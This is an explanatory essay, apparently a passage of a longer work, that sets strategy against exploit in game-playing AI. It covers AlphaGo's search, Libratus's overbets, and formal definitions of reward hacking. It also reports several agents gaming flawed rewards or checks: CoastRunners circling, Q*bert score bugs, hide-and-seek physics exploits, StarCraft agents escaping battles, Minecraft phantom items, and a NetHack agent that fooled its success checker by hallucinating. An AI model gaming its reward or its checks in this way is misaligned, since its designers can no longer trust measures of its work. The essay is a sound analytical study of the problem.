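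Changing the discount factor, gamma, would not make finishing worth more than circling. Lowering gamma reduces the value of the distant finish more than that of the nearby targets, while raising it increases the value of circling for ever. With these payoffs, finishing compares best with circling when gamma is about 0.978, where it is worth 82% as much.

A time limit helps only partly. If the game stopped after 100 steps, the best of these plans would be to do five laps and then head for the finish, for a total of about 22.2. The boat would complete the race, but only at the last moment. The StarCraft agents faced a similar choice: they could kill a Zealot and earn points once, or spare it and keep a source of points available.

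Krakovna and colleagues discuss CoastRunners as an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal so that it has something to learn from. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means giving every state a value and rewarding the agent only for the change in value from one state to the next. A boat would gain points by moving forward along the course and lose them by moving back, so circling back to the same spot would earn nothing overall. This would remove the incentive to circle, but the designers would have to know what counts as progress. That is fairly easy on a racecourse and much harder in NetHack, where a player sometimes has to go back to an earlier level.

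### A definition with two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the idea of a misleading score into mathematics. They start with two reward functions, a true reward that measures what people actually want and a proxy that the system is trained to raise. For any policy π, J(π) is the total reward, discounted if necessary, that the policy earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

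J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the boat example, π heads for the finish and π′ circles in the lagoon. Switching from π to π′ raises the score from 18.2 to 28.4, but a true reward that counted only finishing would fall to zero.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

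Such harmless simplifications are no longer possible once policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the two rewards agree about the best and worst policies, but a third policy is 50% of the way from worst to best on the proxy and 60% of the way on the true reward. A player could follow the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise. This player would do better than the third policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

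The definition is therefore very strict. Suppose a chess engine trained on AlphaZero's score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss plays in an event that awards three points for a win and one for a draw. A player who always draws averages 0 on AlphaZero's score and 1 point in the event. A reckless player who wins 45% of games and loses the rest averages −0.1 and 1.35 points. The two scores rank these players in opposite orders, so the engine's score is hackable, but it would be odd to call it an exploit if the engine accepted too many draws. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

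*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It compares a trained system with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The Stalkers fit this definition well if the base policy is the agents' own earlier play, since they later won less often. Whether the NetHack campers fit depends on which base policy is used. Judged by ascensions, they did worse than human experts but no worse than the other entries, since no entry ascended.

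Both definitions assume that somebody has already written down the true reward as a number. This is reasonable for proving theorems about proxies, but the definitions cannot be used to determine the purpose of a game. If the true reward at the chess club is a win under the rules of chess, a policy that uses the phantom rook can raise the server's count of wins while lowering the true reward. But if the true reward is a win according to the server, it is identical to the proxy, so reward hacking is impossible.

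Skalse and colleagues' definition gives the same answer if the two rewards are swapped, which they call counter-intuitive. In CoastRunners, if the points were declared the true reward and finishing the proxy, the pair would be just as hackable, and a boat that won the race would be the one that failed to serve its purpose. Ruling this out requires some knowledge of boat races.

### Nobody intended the best strategies either

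One objection to judging wins by intent is that it would class the most valuable discoveries as exploits, since nobody planned moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. Designers could also decide afterwards what they had intended, and call a result creative or gaming depending on whether they liked it.

The best reply is that designers can intend a result, such as a win under the rules of Go, without intending any particular style of play. Krakovna and colleagues' definition allows for this because it refers to the intended outcome. OpenAI's researchers would presumably have been pleased if their boat had won by an unusual racing line, and the Lego researchers could have accepted a strange grip. They were disappointed because the boat did not finish the race and the blocks were not stacked.

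This reply works well for chess and Go, where almost everyone agrees on what a win is. It also depends on the rules, because the designers intend a win under the rules, not just any result the program records as a win. The reply is weaker where researchers care about the method. The StarCraft agents that left their troops to the game's built-in player may have won battles that way, but they were supposed to learn to fight, and this defeated that purpose.

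The worry about deciding afterwards is less serious if the designers stated their aim in advance, and the three cases differ in this respect. The StarCraft benchmark's stated goal is win rate, and *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, had already called the result of a full game "the real reward that we care about". The NetHack organisers put ascension first in their published ranking. OpenAI's researchers had only assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect racing, so the case for calling the laps an exploit depends on what most people take a boat race to be.

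CoastRunners also had two sets of designers, the game's developers and the OpenAI researchers who trained an agent to play it. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward given to the agent, which might suggest that the researchers added them, but in OpenAI's account the points came from the game itself. The developers chose to award points for targets and let the targets reappear, and they may not have minded if a player chased a high score. The researchers wanted to measure racing. Circling to hit the same targets clearly defeated the researchers' purpose, but it is much less clear that it defeated the purpose of the game.

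### Reading intent from a game

When nobody has stated the purpose, people have to infer it from the game. Speedrunners do this when they draw up rules for "glitchless" runs. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, they vote on a list of permitted and banned techniques. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand looks for a principle that could replace such votes, because with voting the same run could be a world record one year and invalid the next.

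The difficult techniques use parts of the game that work as the designers intended. If the hero, Link, stands too near an exploding bomb, the blast pushes him away. Runners jump off a ledge while holding a bomb and use the blast to reach places that the designers expected them to visit later. When Link dies, he returns to life at a fixed location, so runners sometimes kill him on purpose to save a long walk. Ricksand borrows a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, and an exploit as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. By these definitions, both techniques are exploits.

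An appeal to the purpose of the game does not handle these techniques well. The most natural interpretation of death in *Ocarina of Time* is that players should avoid it, so a strict reading would ban dying as a means of transport. It would also ban running across lava and accepting the damage, along with much of what people enjoy about speedrunning. But if runners may depart from the designers' intentions in these cases, they need another reason to ban glitches.

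Ricksand also considers whose intentions should count. The actual designers may have failed to convey what they meant, so an alternative is to ask what a hypothetical designer could have meant, judging only by the finished game. He prefers this to asking what an average player would expect, because players' expectations change over time while the game stays the same.

He proposes that a technique belongs in a glitchless run only if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Explosions push people in Link's world, so the bomb jump is allowed. No law of nature there makes Link visit places in a particular order, so runners may skip ahead. Nothing in the story makes Link invincible, so cheat codes that do are not allowed.

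This rule is more precise than asking what the designers wanted, but people can still disagree about how it applies. Ricksand is unsure about a mid-air sword swing that carries Link higher and further, which the sword's weight might explain. Fans could claim that glitches are magic, since magic exists in Link's world and one dungeon is full of solid-looking walls that he has to walk through. Ricksand also concedes that the rule doesn't help with abstract games, which have no fictional world.

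Ricksand's rule would not stop the CoastRunners boat either, because a boat can circle in a lagoon and knock over targets without contradicting anything in the game's world. The rule covers how a runner may reach the end of a game, and the runners have already agreed that the aim is to reach it quickly. The people who entered the boat had made no such agreement, and the laps that ruined its race would have been excellent play in a contest for the highest score.

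## How search and self-play find strategies people had missed

Before Move 37, Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said afterwards, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. His change of mind suggests another way to distinguish a strategy from an exploit. Perhaps AlphaGo had something like an idea, while the boat that circled in its lagoon only stumbled on a trick by trial and error. If so, people could judge a surprising win by how the player found it, without first agreeing on the game's rules or purpose.

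That would work only if strategies and exploits came from different processes. AlphaGo is a good test case because its developers published a detailed account of its method, which consists largely of calculating probabilities.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A position typically offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and was trained for longer, but worked in much the same way.

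AlphaGo's policy network proposes moves. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong players, adjusting it to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. The researchers then improved a copy of this network through self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

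A value network scores each position between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. At first, the researchers trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. They solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

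Tree search combines the two networks. AlphaGo runs a large number of simulations from the current position, and each one goes through these steps:

1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far, choosing at each position the move with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, evaluate the position in two ways, with the value network and by playing the game out quickly with a much cruder policy, and average the results.
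3. Pass this result back up the line, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along it.
4. If simulations have come this way often enough, add the new position to the tree, with a probability from the policy network for each legal move. This probability is the move's prior.

At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because a high average based on only a few visits might be a fluke.

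The exploration bonus in the first step determines whether an unlikely move gets any attention. In position *s*, the search picks the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, and P is the move's prior. N(s, a) is the number of visits to that move, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the search will eventually try even a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability.

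Suppose a position has only two legal moves, with priors and values invented for this example. The familiar move has a prior of 0.999, and every simulation of it returns a value of 0.10, or a 55% chance of winning. The odd move has a prior of 0.001. Its true value is 0.30, or a 65% chance of winning, but its estimated value, Q, stays at 0 until the move is simulated.

After 100 simulations, all of the familiar move, that move scores 0.10 + 0.49 = 0.59 and the odd move scores only 0.05. The familiar move's bonus keeps falling and the odd move's keeps rising, until the odd move has the higher score after about 1,860 simulations. The search then tries the odd move, gets a value of 0.30, and keeps returning to it. After 4,000 simulations, the odd move has about 2,140 visits and the familiar one 1,860, so the program plays the odd move. If the odd move's value had been −0.20, the search would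 have gone back to the familiar move after that one simulation.

If the search had stopped at 3,000 simulations, the familiar move would still have had more visits despite its lower value. To guard against this in matches, AlphaGo searched for longer if the most visited move did not have the highest value.

AlphaGo's search worked best with the original policy network, which imitated people, even though the self-trained copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore started with suggestions based on human habits and departed from those habits through search. Chris Maddison, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search starts with human-like preferences but can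 "overwhelm that bias" when it finds something better.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee, in March 2016. Its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line. The usual objection to a hit that far from the edge is that it gives the opponent too much territory underneath it.

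Some players thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, paused, then spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. The professional player Michael Redmond says in a commentary for the American Go Association that the move surprised him and probably Lee too.

Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". According to a Google Arts & Culture page, AlphaGo calculated this figure as the probability that a player would choose the move. The figure presumably came from the policy network, which had learned from online games, so it is a prediction about the people who played those games, not a count of what professionals do. About 325 points on the board were empty, so the estimate was some thirty times lower than the chance of picking that point at random.

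Most moves that nobody would play are terrible, but the search examined this one despite its low probability. In the two-move example, a prior of 1 in 10,000 would delay the first visit until about 58,000 simulations. A program running on many machines could easily reach that number, since a single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second from an empty board.

The evidence that Move 37 was a good move is fairly strong and does not come from the game alone. Google DeepMind (2026) says the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, and calls this incredible foresight. But AlphaGo only had to judge that positions with the stone there tended to be better for Black, not foresee the later fighting in detail. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points out that Move 37 also justified move 15, a threat that players usually save for much later. The shoulder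 hit at Move 37 helped turn the area around that threat into about ten points of territory.

Another Go program, KataGo, provides a better check. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. This makes it unlikely that the move was just a quirk of AlphaGo's or worked only against Lee. But KataGo also learned through self-play and has serious blind spots of its own.

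AlphaGo's reliance on priors may also have caused its only loss, in the fourth game. Professionals called Lee's move 78 in that game "God's Touch", and AlphaGo had also given this move a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A reply several moves down the tree receives only a small share of the simulations, so if its prior is tiny, the search may end before examining it properly. Maddison does not claim that this explains the loss, because it is difficult to isolate the weakness responsible.

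### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

AlphaGo first learned from human games, though it sometimes departed from the way people usually play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, only through self-play. A single neural network proposed moves and evaluated positions, and the program used about 1,600 simulations to choose each move.

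The researchers trained the network in the same way as AlphaZero's, by adjusting it to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the actual result, z, with the result the network predicted, v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

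The second term allows discoveries to accumulate. In the earlier example, the odd move began with a prior of 0.001 and ended with more than half of the visits. Training would raise its prior towards that share, so the next search would consider the move almost at once and could use its time to look for a better one. Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other.

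With only 1,600 simulations for each move, though, a search might never try a move whose prior was 0.001. The researchers therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. If the noise gave the odd move a probability of 0.2, its prior would rise to about 0.05, and the search in the example would try it after about 20 simulations instead of 1,860. The noise made the program try strange moves, and the search could still reject the bad ones.

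Over three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people know about Go, though in a different order. After three hours, it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

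Silver and colleagues also tracked AlphaGo Zero's joseki, the standard sequences that players use in the corners of the board, and showed when five that are common in professional play first appeared in its games. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. Silver has since recalled that the program discovered all the joseki that humans played, which goes beyond the five in the paper.

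The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate human moves. It correctly predicted 54% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days. But AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within 24 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. So on the whole, its differences from human play were not just mistakes.

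Some of the strategies found through self-play were mistakes. Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. It had found this move by the same process that later found the strong new variation, and the difference in quality became clear only when later, stronger versions of the program played against both.

Whether a strategy is new also depends on what people already know. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Agents that learned independently always ended up betraying each other. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that takes account of how an agent's actions will change what its opponent learns, found tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy of cooperating first and betraying only in reply to a betrayal. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS,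 found a form of extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best choice but keeps the larger share of the gains. Theorists had described this strategy only about a decade earlier. If the experiment had come first, the same behavior would have counted as a machine's discovery.

Silver argues that self-play is creative because it constantly tries new ideas and keeps those that work. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it does not help to separate strategies from exploits. The CoastRunners boat learned to go round in circles in the same way, by trying things and keeping what worked. Dharna and colleagues likewise attribute breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process.

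### Learning from regret in poker

AlphaGo's kind of search does not transfer easily to poker, because poker players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a large bet in poker depends on which other hands the player would bet the same way, whereas the value of a position in Go does not depend on what the player would have done in other positions. If a poker player bets heavily only when her cards are excellent, her opponents will learn to fold.

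A simplified final round of betting shows the problem. The pot contains 100 chips. One player, the bettor, holds an unbeatable hand 40% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The opponent doesn't know which it is and has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet or decline. If the bettor bets, the opponent can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose the pot. If the bettor declines, the better hand takes the pot, so the bettor wins 40 chips on average.

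The bettor needs a mix of honest bets and bluffs that the opponent cannot exploit. Such a mix is part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.

Regret minimisation finds such strategies through self-play. The program plays both sides, and after each hand it calculates how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose the bettor always bets 100 chips with the unbeatable hand and sometimes bluffs with the worthless one. The opponent might learn as follows:

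1. The opponent folds to a bluff and gets nothing. Calling would have won 200 chips, the pot plus the bet, so the program records a regret of 200 for not calling.
2. The program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret. Only calling has any so far, so the opponent calls the next bet. This time the bettor has the unbeatable hand, and the opponent loses 100 chips. The program records a regret of 100 for not folding.
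3. The totals are now 200 for calling and 100 for folding, so the opponent will call the next bet with a probability of two thirds.

The program also keeps totals for the bettor. If the opponent calls too often, bluffs lose money and the bettor learns to bluff less. Calling then becomes unprofitable, so the opponent folds more, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The strategies may keep cycling like this, but their averages over all the hands approach an equilibrium. At this game's equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with a third of the worthless hands and the opponent calls half of the bets.

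A full game of poker has an enormous number of possible decisions, depending on the cards and the earlier bets. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate regret totals for each one. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that decision, but ignores how likely the player's own choices are to lead there. The program therefore keeps learning about lines of play it currently avoids, much as AlphaGo's exploration bonus eventually leads it to search a neglected move.

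Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed, used this approach to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. In no-limit games, players may bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the full game far too large to solve directly. Libratus therefore started with a strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes. In the later rounds of a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, which accounted for its opponent's exact bet. Between sessions, it filled gaps in the original strategy, guided by the bet sizes the professionals had used.

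Dharna and colleagues call Libratus "neural-network-based", but this appears to be wrong, because Libratus used tables of strategies and regrets for its calculations. They may have confused it with DeepStack, another poker program from the same period, which combined regret minimisation with a trained neural network.

At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held. Brown calls this "golden information", because players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. The professionals still lost, so the program's success did not depend on hiding a simple trick. Even an opponent who knows exactly how often an equilibrium strategy bluffs can't profit from that knowledge.

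### Why very large bets pay

Brown says people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot, which players call an overbet. The simplified game shows why this can be a good idea.

An opponent who calls a bet of B chips risks B to win 100 + B. The bettor can make calling and folding equally good for the opponent by choosing the share of bluffs so that

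bluffs × (100 + B) = 40% × B.

For a bet of 100, bluffs should make up 20% of all hands. The bettor also bets the unbeatable hands, which brings the total to 60% of hands. Because the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, the bettor's average is the same as if the opponent always folded. The bettor would then win 100 chips 60% of the time, for an average of 60.

With a bet of 1,000, the bettor can bluff with up to about 36% of all hands. The bettor now bets about 76% of the time and earns an average of about 76. The opponent has to call 100 / (100 + B) of the time, which is just often enough to make bluffing break even.

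| Bet | Bluffs, as a share of all hands | Share of bets the opponent calls | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 67% | 53 |
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 9% | 76 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 1% | 80 |

The extra money comes from the unbeatable hands. The opponent calls a bet of 1,000 only one time in eleven, but each call adds ten times as many chips as a call of a 100-chip bet. The unbeatable hand therefore earns an average of 191 chips instead of 150, while the bluffs break even at both bet sizes.

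The mix of hands a player bets matters as much as the size of the bet. A player who bet 1,000 with every hand would lose an average of 160 chips against an opponent who always called. If the player bet 1,000 only with the unbeatable hand, the opponent would always fold, and the player would earn 40, the same as without betting.

The bettor's strong hand also has to be nearly unbeatable. Suppose one time in twenty the opponent has an even better hand and always calls with it, but still calls the same share of bets overall as before. The strong hand then earns an average of 135 chips with a bet of 100, but only about 86 with a bet of 1,000, less than the 95 it would earn with no bet. This fits Brown's qualification that overbets work only "in the right spots, with the right balance of hands".

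Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes wondering whether Libratus was bluffing. He took their difficulty as a sign that the program was playing well. In the simplified game, balanced bluffing produces this difficulty because it makes calling and folding worth the same to the opponent.

An overbet in the right situation is a novel strategy that does not depend on an opponent's weakness. The opponent in the table makes no mistakes and knows the bettor's strategy, and the larger bet still earns more. Dharna and colleagues conclude from Libratus that a strong enough system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game. That may be true of some systems, and unfamiliarity may have increased the professionals' losses, but overbets can work without exploiting human expectations.

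### Why people had missed these strategies

Go players have a saying that stones on the fourth line bring influence, stones on the third bring territory, and stones on the second bring defeat. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. The stones separated two of White's groups, and AlphaGo then gained a winning advantage by wearing down White's influence on both sides. Baker and Fan think most players would have rejected this sequence immediately.

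Players had also long considered it a mistake to invade a corner at its 3-3 point early in the game. The invasion secures the corner, but the textbook sequence that follows gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded but left out the last few exchanges of that sequence, so it gained the territory and gave away only moderate influence. Players had rejected the invasion itself because of a flaw in the usual follow-up. Redmond told the American Go Association that AlphaGo's early invasions had shocked professionals when it played them in just two of 60 games. In a later series of 50 games, it made about 40 such invasions.

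Maxims like these resemble the priors in AlphaGo's search. They save time and are usually right, because generations of players have tested them. But a person can examine only a few lines of play before choosing a move, and may never consider one that a maxim rules out. AlphaGo learned the same bias from human games, but it ran enough simulations to overcome it.

Brown says that strong poker players ignored overbets, or huge bets, for a long time because they associated them with weak players, many of whom go all-in for no good reason. The strong players were right that these players bet badly, since an unbalanced overbet can lose a great deal. But they blamed the size of the bet for losses that came from choosing the wrong hands.

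Experience would have been slow to correct them, because the results of large bets vary so much. In the simplified game, the bettor gains about 16 chips a hand by betting 1,000 instead of 100. But a player would need to try each size about 1,300 times before the difference stood out clearly from luck (taking twice the standard error as the threshold). Such situations come up rarely at a real table, and a few expensive failures might put someone off, whereas a program can play the same situation against itself as many times as necessary.

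People also missed some strategies partly because they avoid risk. Baker and Fan describe exchanges that strengthen the opponent now for a possible advantage later. Go players usually avoid these exchanges because they "pay a definite price for uncertain profit". AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning, so a line with a 60% chance of winning was better than one with a 55% chance, however uncomfortable it looked.

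Dharna and colleagues give an example from Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers before the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk to each other. Germany traditionally relies on its army, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective. He suspects that he and other experienced players would do better on average by copying it, but he doesn't play the full opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

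This may not be a mistake on Zijlstra's part, since he says experienced players learn to hold back to get more consistent results, and a player may reasonably prefer consistency to a higher average. The German opening also depended on the other players. France could have attacked the weak border, but most people playing France didn't, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat.

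## How the same search finds faults in the program

AlphaGo and Libratus learned from programs that followed the rules of Go and poker. When a program contains a fault, much the same learning methods that produce good strategies can find it by trial and error. Researchers described several such cases in video games and simulated playgrounds between 2018 and 2023.

### A million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a simple form of trial and error that dates from the 1970s, to train systems to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. Each system received recent screen images and selected joystick movements. Its reward was its total score in the game.

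An evolution strategy does not look ahead or work out which move deserved the credit. It starts with a neural network whose settings, θ, are random. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds different random changes, ε, to each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50:

θ_new = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

Here ε₁ stands for the changes in the highest-scoring copy, ε₂ for those in the next, and so on. The step size is σ, and the weights, w, fall from about 8% for the first copy to almost nothing for the fiftieth. A copy's score affects its weight only through its rank, so a copy that comes first because of a bug gets the same 8% as one that comes first through skill.

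This one formula produced very different kinds of play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the best agent opened a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, which scores many points from a single bounce. Other learning systems had found the same strategy, and it is simply good play. In Q*bert, instead of finishing the level, an agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one. This is a score exploit if the aim is to complete levels, though not necessarily if the aim is a high score.

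Another Q*bert agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and his co-authors, who noticed this when they inspected the agents' games, wrote that they did not know why it happened. The bug was previously unknown, according to Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack*. The researchers do not report fixing it. They were comparing algorithms on a standard set of games, and a corrected Q*bert would have made their scores harder to compare with others'.

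### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which played in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so the other team could not move it. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team received a reward for using the objects.

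The hiders had at first learned to run away forever behind a wall, until the researchers fenced the playground. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, says they learned the trick only in rare cases. Both could be true if the hiders learned it in only a few training runs but it always worked in those runs.

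In the fenced playground, the hiders took about 25 million games to learn to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in by ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the playground and locking them there. The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter. This worked because the program let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building.

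Other tricks relied on how the program handled collisions. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle and launched themselves upwards. OpenAI said it had not known that its environment allowed some of the strategies its agents found.

The reward was little help in noticing any of this, because one team's gain was the other's loss. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, since a team of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues therefore also measured how far the agents moved each type of object and counted how many they locked. Even in these figures, surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement, from which no one could have inferred that a seeker was riding on the box.

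### StarCraft and Minecraft

The StarCraft agents that left the fighting to the game's built-in player could move individual soldiers and order them to attack. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in early experiments without reward shaping, so the agents presumably earned points only for winning. The team thought the rising reward meant the agents were learning to fight, and discovered the escape only when they looked at the battles. Repairing the boundary kept the built-in player from stepping in.

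The agents that let enemy shields recover had been earning points for damage, which is only a rough guide to winning. The agents that ran away were scored on the right measure, but a fault in the program let them raise their score without learning to fight.

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse. The agents first learned to imitate players in online videos, then practised by trial and error, with rewards for obtaining items. Players normally make items from materials they have gathered. But if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has laid out the ingredients, the item appears in the inventory anyway. This item uses no materials and is useless, and the game does not record it as crafted, but the researchers' reward function still counted it.

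An agent could thus collect the reward for a crafting table without having one, and then be unable to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires the table. The researchers suspected that these phantom items were the main reason some of their agents never learned even the steps leading up to a pickaxe.

Agents that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not fall into this trap. Human players make real tables and tools in those minutes, so these agents already made them often enough to earn the later rewards, which a phantom table makes impossible to earn. If every item were worth one point, a phantom table would earn only one point in total, while a real table and a pickaxe would earn two.

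### Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack

Better exploration had the opposite effect in NetHack. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon (*The NetHack Learning Environment*, 2020). A player has to survive many fights, find several staircases and often search whole levels to get there. The agents received 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without copying human games.

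Klissarov and his co-authors added a second reward based on a language model's general knowledge. NetHack reports events in short messages, such as "The door opens" or "You kill the newt!". The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, and asked which one suggested better progress. They then trained a small network to give each message a number, r, so that the chance of Llama 2 preferring message *a* to message *b* was

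e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If *a* has a value of 2 and *b* a value of 1, for example, this chance is about 73%. During training, the agent earned a message's value when the message appeared, but only if that value was in the upper half of the range. A message's second appearance in a game earned an eighth as much as the first, and its third a twenty-seventh, so the agent could not build up a large reward by repeatedly opening and closing a door.

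With both rewards, the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of games according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. The other methods the researchers tested made no meaningful progress. But when the researchers inspected the agent's behaviour, they found that it almost never went past the first level.

The agent survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without fighting, even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The code that checked for task completion then detected an Oracle next to the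 agent and recorded a success.

The fault was in the code that researchers had added to turn NetHack into a test. That code checked what the agent saw instead of what was there. NetHack itself was working properly, since hallucination is part of the game and a human player could have pressed the same keys.

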